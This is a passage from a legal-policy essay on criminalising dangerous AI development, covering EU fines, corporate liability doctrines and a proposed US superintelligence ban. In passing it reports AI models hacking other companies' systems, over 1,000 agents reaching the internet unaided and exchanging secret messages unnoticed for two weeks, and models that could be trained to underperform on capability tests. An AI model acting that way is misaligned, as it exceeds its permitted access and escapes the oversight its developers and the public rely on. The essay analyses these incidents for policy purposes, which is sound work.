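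Companies' duties began in 2025, but Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate or fine companies until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that enforcement began that day.

For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fines are €1.4 billion for a forbidden practice and €600 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. California's maximum penalty does not rise with company size, so a large company might treat the penalty as a small business expense, although bad publicity could cost it more.

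The amended AI Act also lets the EU's AI Office impose daily payments on certain companies until they comply, including those that build AI products on their own general-purpose models. The limit is 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover, which is about €2.7 million a day for the same company. The AI Office must publish its decisions, including the companies' names and any penalties. A public finding of serious wrongdoing together with a billion-euro fine looks much more like punishment in Feinberg's sense than a parking ticket, so the company's right to be heard matters a great deal.

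### Permissible risk or a new offence

Sachoulidou explains the doctrine of permissible risk by comparing AI with cars, nuclear power plants and the internet. Banning any of these would have prevented harm but lost the benefits, so the law tolerates the risk that remains after people take proper precautions. A developer who kept up with the state of the art would not be criminally negligent if her system still hurt someone.

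Under this approach, victims must put up with some harm, and society must decide how much risk to accept before it has much experience with AI. The precautions may also come from technical standards that companies help to write, and Sachoulidou worries that these may be designed to keep the industry's costs down. If the precautions stop deserving trust, lawmakers should reconsider what the law permits.

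The alternative is a new endangerment offence. One proposal would make it a crime to release an AI system with unlimited ability to learn but without sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a particular decision caused a particular injury. Sachoulidou doubts that this would encourage innovation and fears that it could criminalise too much. Most EU countries also produce few AI systems, so their legislators may lack the expertise to write the offence well. Sachoulidou still favours legislating, but only with a thorough understanding of the industry.

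The two approaches can work together if the law permits carefully managed risks below a fixed limit but not above it. The proposed release offence is not a per se limit, because a court would have to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient.

### Making companies criminally liable

The break-in at Hugging Face prompted new proposals for prosecuting AI companies. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that existing law does not fit such cases. American law can make a company guilty because of an employee's crime, and English law because of a senior manager's, but both require a human with a guilty mind. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would let courts treat a company's AI as an employee. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were.

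Slabe's alternative is based on a 2023 British offence of failing to prevent fraud. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold. Using a model internally would count as deployment, so the offence could cover accidents during testing. The company would avoid conviction if it showed that it had probably taken reasonable precautions.

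This offence would complement a per se limit but could not replace one, because it applies only after harm has happened. It also puts much of the burden of proof on the company, which Slabe defends on the ground that the company has the evidence about its own precautions. That is a fair reason for fining a company but a weak one for imprisoning a person, since a court would have to convict even if it thought there was a 45 per cent chance that the precautions were reasonable.

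A court would also have to decide what counts as reasonable. Krook points to an English rule that professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, provided the practice withstands logical scrutiny. That condition matters here because a handful of AI companies could easily share the same bad practice.

Krook also discusses an Australian approach called "systems intentionality", under which a court can infer a company's state of mind from its policies and procedures. A court could then find a company with no process for testing its models reckless, even if no manager had decided to take the risk. The approach could also cover a company that had deliberately arranged never to add up its training runs.

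Krook would go further and create strict liability offences for AI developers whose systems threaten society as a whole, by analogy with chemicals that leak into rivers. Krook concedes that this may be difficult in practice, because users can still get around safeguards despite many years of research on preventing it. A company could therefore be guilty even if it had taken every known precaution.

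For that reason, Slabe rejects strict criminal liability. If the state convicted careful companies along with careless ones, a conviction would carry less condemnation, and companies might give up useful work. Slabe accepts strict liability for missing a reporting deadline and is sympathetic to Gabriel Weil's proposal that developers should pay for the damage their systems do even if they took every care. This division seems right, because making a company pay compensates the victim without declaring that the company did wrong.

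Slabe also argues that a conviction can support orders to withdraw a model or reform a company. But the European Commission can already order corrective measures without a conviction, so the stronger reason for using criminal law is that a court would examine a company's safeguards in a public trial.

### Scapegoats, cautious researchers and secrets

Criminal penalties may fall on the wrong people. Sachoulidou warns against blaming a human supervisor just so that somebody is responsible. An engineer who watches hundreds of agents at once may have the authority to stop them but no time to notice what they are doing. Prosecutors may also find it easier to build a case against the employee who started a training run than against the executives who set an impossible deadline.

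The American case of *United States v. Park* (1975), which Slabe cites, suggests a partial answer. John Park was the president of a supermarket chain that had rats in one of its warehouses. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, although he had left the cleaning to others, because he had the authority to correct the problem. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation would have had a defence. Park was fined $250, which is consistent with Feinberg's point about strict liability. An AI law could similarly hold people responsible if they had the power to stop a project, but it should require proof of personal fault before sending any of them to prison.

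Slabe also describes helping to introduce Australian offences under which company officers can face up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death at work. Those offences require a death and proof of negligence, so they do not support a similar sentence for merely breaching a restriction on AI capabilities.

Severe penalties could also discourage lawful research. A company may accept a small legal risk because it expects large profits, but a junior researcher gets little of the profit and could spend years in prison, so she may avoid any project near the limit. Requiring proof that she was reckless about crossing the limit would reassure her, since she would not go to prison for an honest mistake in counting. A service that answered questions about planned projects would also help.

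Secrecy may be the most serious problem. Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models only because it searched its records after the Hugging Face break-in, and Meta later made a similar disclosure. If disclosing an intrusion had meant confessing to a serious crime, the companies' lawyers might well have advised them not to look.

A simple calculation shows how the penalty affects the choice. Suppose a company that reports a breach pays a fine *F*. If it hides the breach, the regulator discovers it with probability *d*, and the company then pays *F* plus an extra fine *C* for concealment. Reporting is cheaper when

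*F* < *d*(*F* + *C*)

which means that

*C* > *F*(1 − *d*) / *d*

If the regulator discovers one hidden breach in five and the normal fine, *F*, is $10 million, the extra fine must be more than $40 million. If companies that report promptly pay only a quarter of the normal fine, an extra fine of just over $2.5 million is enough.

Prison terms can't grow in the same way. If a breach alone can bring most of a working lifetime in prison, the legislature can add little more for hiding it. The legislature could promise immunity to those who come forward, but an engineer who has just seen an alarming test result would have to trust that promise before she told anyone.

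## Applying the tests to the proposed US ban on superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in the US Congress. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The bill is a good test case because it combines a capability threshold, a compute trigger and a list of forbidden traits, and violators could go to prison.

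### What the bill forbids

The sponsors released a one-page summary on 3 September, almost three weeks before the bill, and the two define superintelligence differently. The summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its model Astra the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that can do most things about as well as people. If Brockman was right, the summary's definition would have banned a product that customers could already use.

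The text as introduced sets a higher bar. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that a system counts if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The bill also bans much more than superintelligence. Del Schlangen, in a November 2026 article for the magazine Reason, explains that it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that it lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and using a system only inside a company counts as deploying it. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’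 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system publicly.

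These provisions are hard to reconcile. Most frontier models probably have at least one of the six traits, since nearly all of them can deceive somebody. If the ban on precursors continued after the pause ended, the department could lawfully approve very few advanced systems. Under the summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which partly addresses the problem, but a developer would still have to possess a model while removing a capability from it.

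### The sponsors and their critics

The sponsors argue mainly from recent accidents. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their AI hacked into other companies' systems. It describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and says the company took nearly two weeks to notice. These incidents are good evidence that companies cannot reliably control their current agents, but weaker evidence about a catastrophe, because the agents did limited damage. The press release also mentions that people have used AI to create new viruses, then warns of bioweapons that might kill tens of millions, without explaining what an attacker would still have to do to get from one to the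 other.

The sponsors also quote the companies' promises. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if its technology advanced beyond what it could operate safely, and Meta and Anthropic made similar commitments. This is a fair point against companies that say a mandatory pause is unthinkable. But the promises applied only if safeguards were inadequate, so they give more support to a pause that ends when there are good rules than to a ban on a trait regardless of safeguards.

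Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

Critics dispute both the ban's aim and its wording. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF (2026), called a ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which takes the danger seriously, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

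Schlangen makes the most specific criticism, that the bill would outlaw models already in use. He relies partly on the sponsors' September statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". He also objects that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, and that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

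### Do today's models "greatly accelerate" AI research?

In November, METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, published the best evidence on this, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied training compute, staffing, employee surveys and performance data for released and unreleased models.

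In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported the team's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

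The word "twice" therefore overstates how much AI contributed. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been 1.2, so AI made research about 67 per cent faster. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. For simplicity, the table applies the same 80 per cent share to each figure.

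| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without the extra help from AI | Speed-up due to that help |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.02 times | 8% |
| 1.4 times | 1.08 times | 30% |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 67% |
| 2.9 times | 1.38 times | 110% |

Most people would call 110 per cent a great acceleration, but few would say that of 8 per cent. The figures leave out whatever help AI was already giving in the earlier period, so its total contribution is larger. A jury would have to decide where between the two figures "greatly" begins, and then which row was right.

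Schlangen points out that the word "automate" needs no such adverb, but it is unclear how much of the process a model must automate. If writing code for an experiment is enough, every good programming model has the trait. If the model must do the whole job, from choosing the question to training its successor, METR's evidence does not show that Anthropic's models have the trait, because it describes people working faster with AI.

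So today's leading models may well have the first trait. The bill's wording does not settle this, but its sponsors interpret it to mean that these models do.

### Reason

Many people in the industry accept that nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. If they are right, the proposed ban passes the first test, because building a system that could destroy humanity, without knowing how to control it, directly creates a danger. The Harmful Conduct Principle therefore gives a reason to forbid building it.

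A ban on systems that merely beat people at most tasks is harder to justify, because being good at law and chemistry does not in itself harm anyone. The legislature has to justify it indirectly, by arguing that banning all such systems is the only practical way to stop the dangerous ones. That argument seems sound for now, but it would fail if researchers learned to control these systems reliably, so the word "permanently" is the hardest part of the ban to defend.

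The precursor ban is two steps removed from harm, because a trait may lead to a superintelligent system and that system may then cause harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that allowing a trait creates a one in ten chance that someone builds superintelligence, and that superintelligence has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. Allowing the trait then creates a one in 100 chance of catastrophe. But the bill also bans superintelligence itself. If that ban would stop nine out of ten attempts to build it, the precursor ban would remove only the remaining one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe.

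A 1 in 1,000 chance is still a large risk if the catastrophe is human extinction. Double remoteness does not defeat the reason, but makes it depend on two uncertain estimates and on how badly the main ban would work. Supporters would say the main ban might work very badly, because a system that improved itself quickly could cross the ban's threshold before anyone had tested it.

The phrase "could lead to" also gives the wrong reason for restricting several of the traits. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen or breaks into hospital computers is dangerous even if it never leads to superintelligence. The bill would be easier to defend if it restricted these abilities for the harm they can do now. It needs the argument about superintelligence only for research automation and self-modification.

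### Imputation

Whether it is fair to hold a developer responsible for what follows depends on whether other people freely choose the later steps. If a laboratory has its own model develop a more capable successor without further human decisions, no one else's free choice comes between the laboratory and the result. If the laboratory sells the model to a university, and a rival later copies the university's methods to build superintelligence, both the university and the rival have made their own choices. Under Baker's test, the laboratory would be excused in the second case unless the harm was grave enough to override fairness.

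The bill does not make this distinction, and its wording makes many more people responsible. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model to summarise its records "possesses" a system that may be able to hack. A pension fund that buys shares in a large technology company arguably "funds" one. Neither endorses an attack or has any control over the model's development. The test of imputation therefore supports applying the bill to developers who run automated research, but not to most investors and ordinary users.

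A fair limit also has to cover enough contributors to reduce the danger. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. President Trump, who opposes international control of AI, said the same week that America was ahead of everyone "by a lot". If he is right, the objection is weaker, because stopping the American laboratories would delay the most capable systems until somebody else caught up. The delay would be useful only if governments used it to reach an agreement.

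### Proof

There is a good case for not requiring proof that a particular superintelligent system would do harm, because reassuring test results are weak evidence that a system is safe. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the system fell under the bill's ban.

Anyone applying the definition would have to decide which humans a system must outperform to beat "human cognitive performance". Suppose a model takes 100 tests and beats the average adult on 85 of them but the leading expert on only 30. It would count as superintelligent if the standard were the average adult, but would fall well short if it were the leading expert. The other half of the definition is harder to apply, because nobody can directly test whether a system is able to destroy humanity.

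The pause does much better here, because its line is a count of operations.

An inspector can show that a model has one precursor trait, the ability to hack, by watching it break into a test computer. The capacity to deceive is much too easy to prove, since any chatbot that can bluff in a card game has it. Even a spam filter that updates itself as new messages arrive arguably has another of the traits, the ability to modify its own functions.

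Proving the first trait would be like proving unfitness to drive before 1967, when doctors regularly disagreed about who was unfit. METR's team had far more access than an outsider normally gets, but still ended up with a wide range. METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative. A regulator with legal powers could see all of it, but would still have to interpret it. Kinniment and colleagues, also at METR, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Using this trait as a test would therefore be as severe as a per se limit, but would lack the certainty that is supposed to justify such a limit.

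### Breadth

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. The reviewers also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. That is sensible for a warning, which should come before the danger. But if the bill's first trait is about as easy to reach as that threshold, the precursor ban would catch models that independent reviewers consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

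Banning a system for any one of six traits increases the number of such cases. Suppose each trait has a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless systems, and that the tests make their mistakes independently. The chance that a harmless system fails at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

If the law required two traits, the figure would fall to about 3 per cent. Real tests would sometimes be wrong about the same models, so the drop would be smaller. A two-trait rule would also miss a model whose only dangerous ability was designing pathogens, so it would suit research automation and deception better than weapons.

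The precursor ban almost certainly fails the majoritarian condition today, because most models with one of these traits neither do serious harm nor create an unjustified risk of it. It might pass the break-even test if the possible loss is extinction. But a milder rule, such as requiring strong security and independent tests for models with dangerous abilities, could provide much of the same benefit. Castro gives no figures for the benefits he claims in medicine and productivity, but a ban on nearly all frontier models would give up a great deal.

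The ban on superintelligence fares better because no hospital or other user depends on such a system yet. The public would still lose possible future benefits, perhaps enormous ones.

The pause's compute threshold covers nearly all frontier models, including harmless ones. That is tolerable if the pause is short, but the bill sets no end date, and how long the pause lasts depends partly on filling government posts. Departments are rarely fully staffed, and a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty.

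### Penalty

The summary compares the maximum prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison works reasonably well for a company that knowingly builds superintelligence. Someone who assembles a nuclear bomb knows what it is, and no private person has a peaceful use for one. But a precursor to superintelligence is more like enriched uranium, which can help make a bomb and also fuels power stations. Governments license and inspect the people who handle enriched uranium.

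Schlangen's objection to punishing recklessness seems mistaken on its own, since recklessness is a reasonable minimum level of fault for a prison sentence. The problem is combining recklessness with vague traits, because for most of the traits the fault requirement would then protect almost nobody. Any manager at a frontier laboratory knows that her model *might* count as greatly accelerating research, if only because the sponsors have said that today's models automate it. If she carries on, a prosecutor could call her reckless, even though she could not have found out whether she was breaking the law.

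The Associated Press reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison "in some cases". A long sentence could be fair for an executive who secretly built a system she knew to be superintelligent, but not for someone who possessed a model that can hack, when the prosecutor has proved nothing about how anyone used or guarded it.

According to the summary, companies could also face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves the company. This would harm thousands of employees and customers who had no part in the violation. It would also give a company that broke the ban by mistake a strong reason to hide it.

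### How Congress could redraft it

The ban on superintelligence could pass these tests with a better definition, and the pause could pass with a firm way to end it. The precursor ban needs much more work, and all three changes would require the bill's supporters to give something up.

| Present rule | Possible change | What supporters would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence beats human performance in most domains or tasks | It beats leading experts on a stated share of tasks that the department chooses | Companies could train models to do badly on those tasks |
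| Any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence makes a system unlawful | A closed list of abilities, each with a test and a score, triggers licensing and security duties | Some dangerous systems would stay legal while the department examined them |
| No system may "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | No system may train or redesign its successor without human approval | People could still use AI to speed up their own research |
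| Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a forbidden system | The offence covers those who control training or release, and investors who know of a breach | Investors would have less reason to ask questions |
| The pause lasts until the department is fully staffed | The pause ends when the rules take effect, and Congress must review it every year | Companies would lobby for weak rules at each review |
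| Reckless violations can lead to prison | For precursors, prison follows only if the developer ignores an official notice or hides a breach | The first violation would cost a company much less |

Whether the second change is wise depends mostly on how quickly superintelligence would follow research automation. If it would take several years, a licensing system has time to work, and a ban would block useful models for years while adding little safety. If it would take a few months, superintelligence could arrive before the department finished reviewing an application. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, and Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such extrapolations can easily be wrong, but a legislator who found this one convincing would have a good reason to ban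 automated research outright while licensing the other traits.

Some narrower proposals take roughly that approach. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress and thought it might win Republican support. Schlangen reports that when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which does not define recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *"Civilizational extinction risk"*). ControlAI's British draft bill would prohibit precursors only where appropriate, so it could treat a model that can bluff at cards differently from one that can design a pathogen, but someone would still have to decide what "appropriate" means.

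A narrow ban would avoid most of the problems of a broad one, but it would work only if it defined self-improvement well. If it covered only systems that design their successors without human input, a laboratory could comply by having an engineer click "approve" on changes she did not understand. The law would have to require that the engineer understand each change well enough to refuse it, and have the time and authority to do so.
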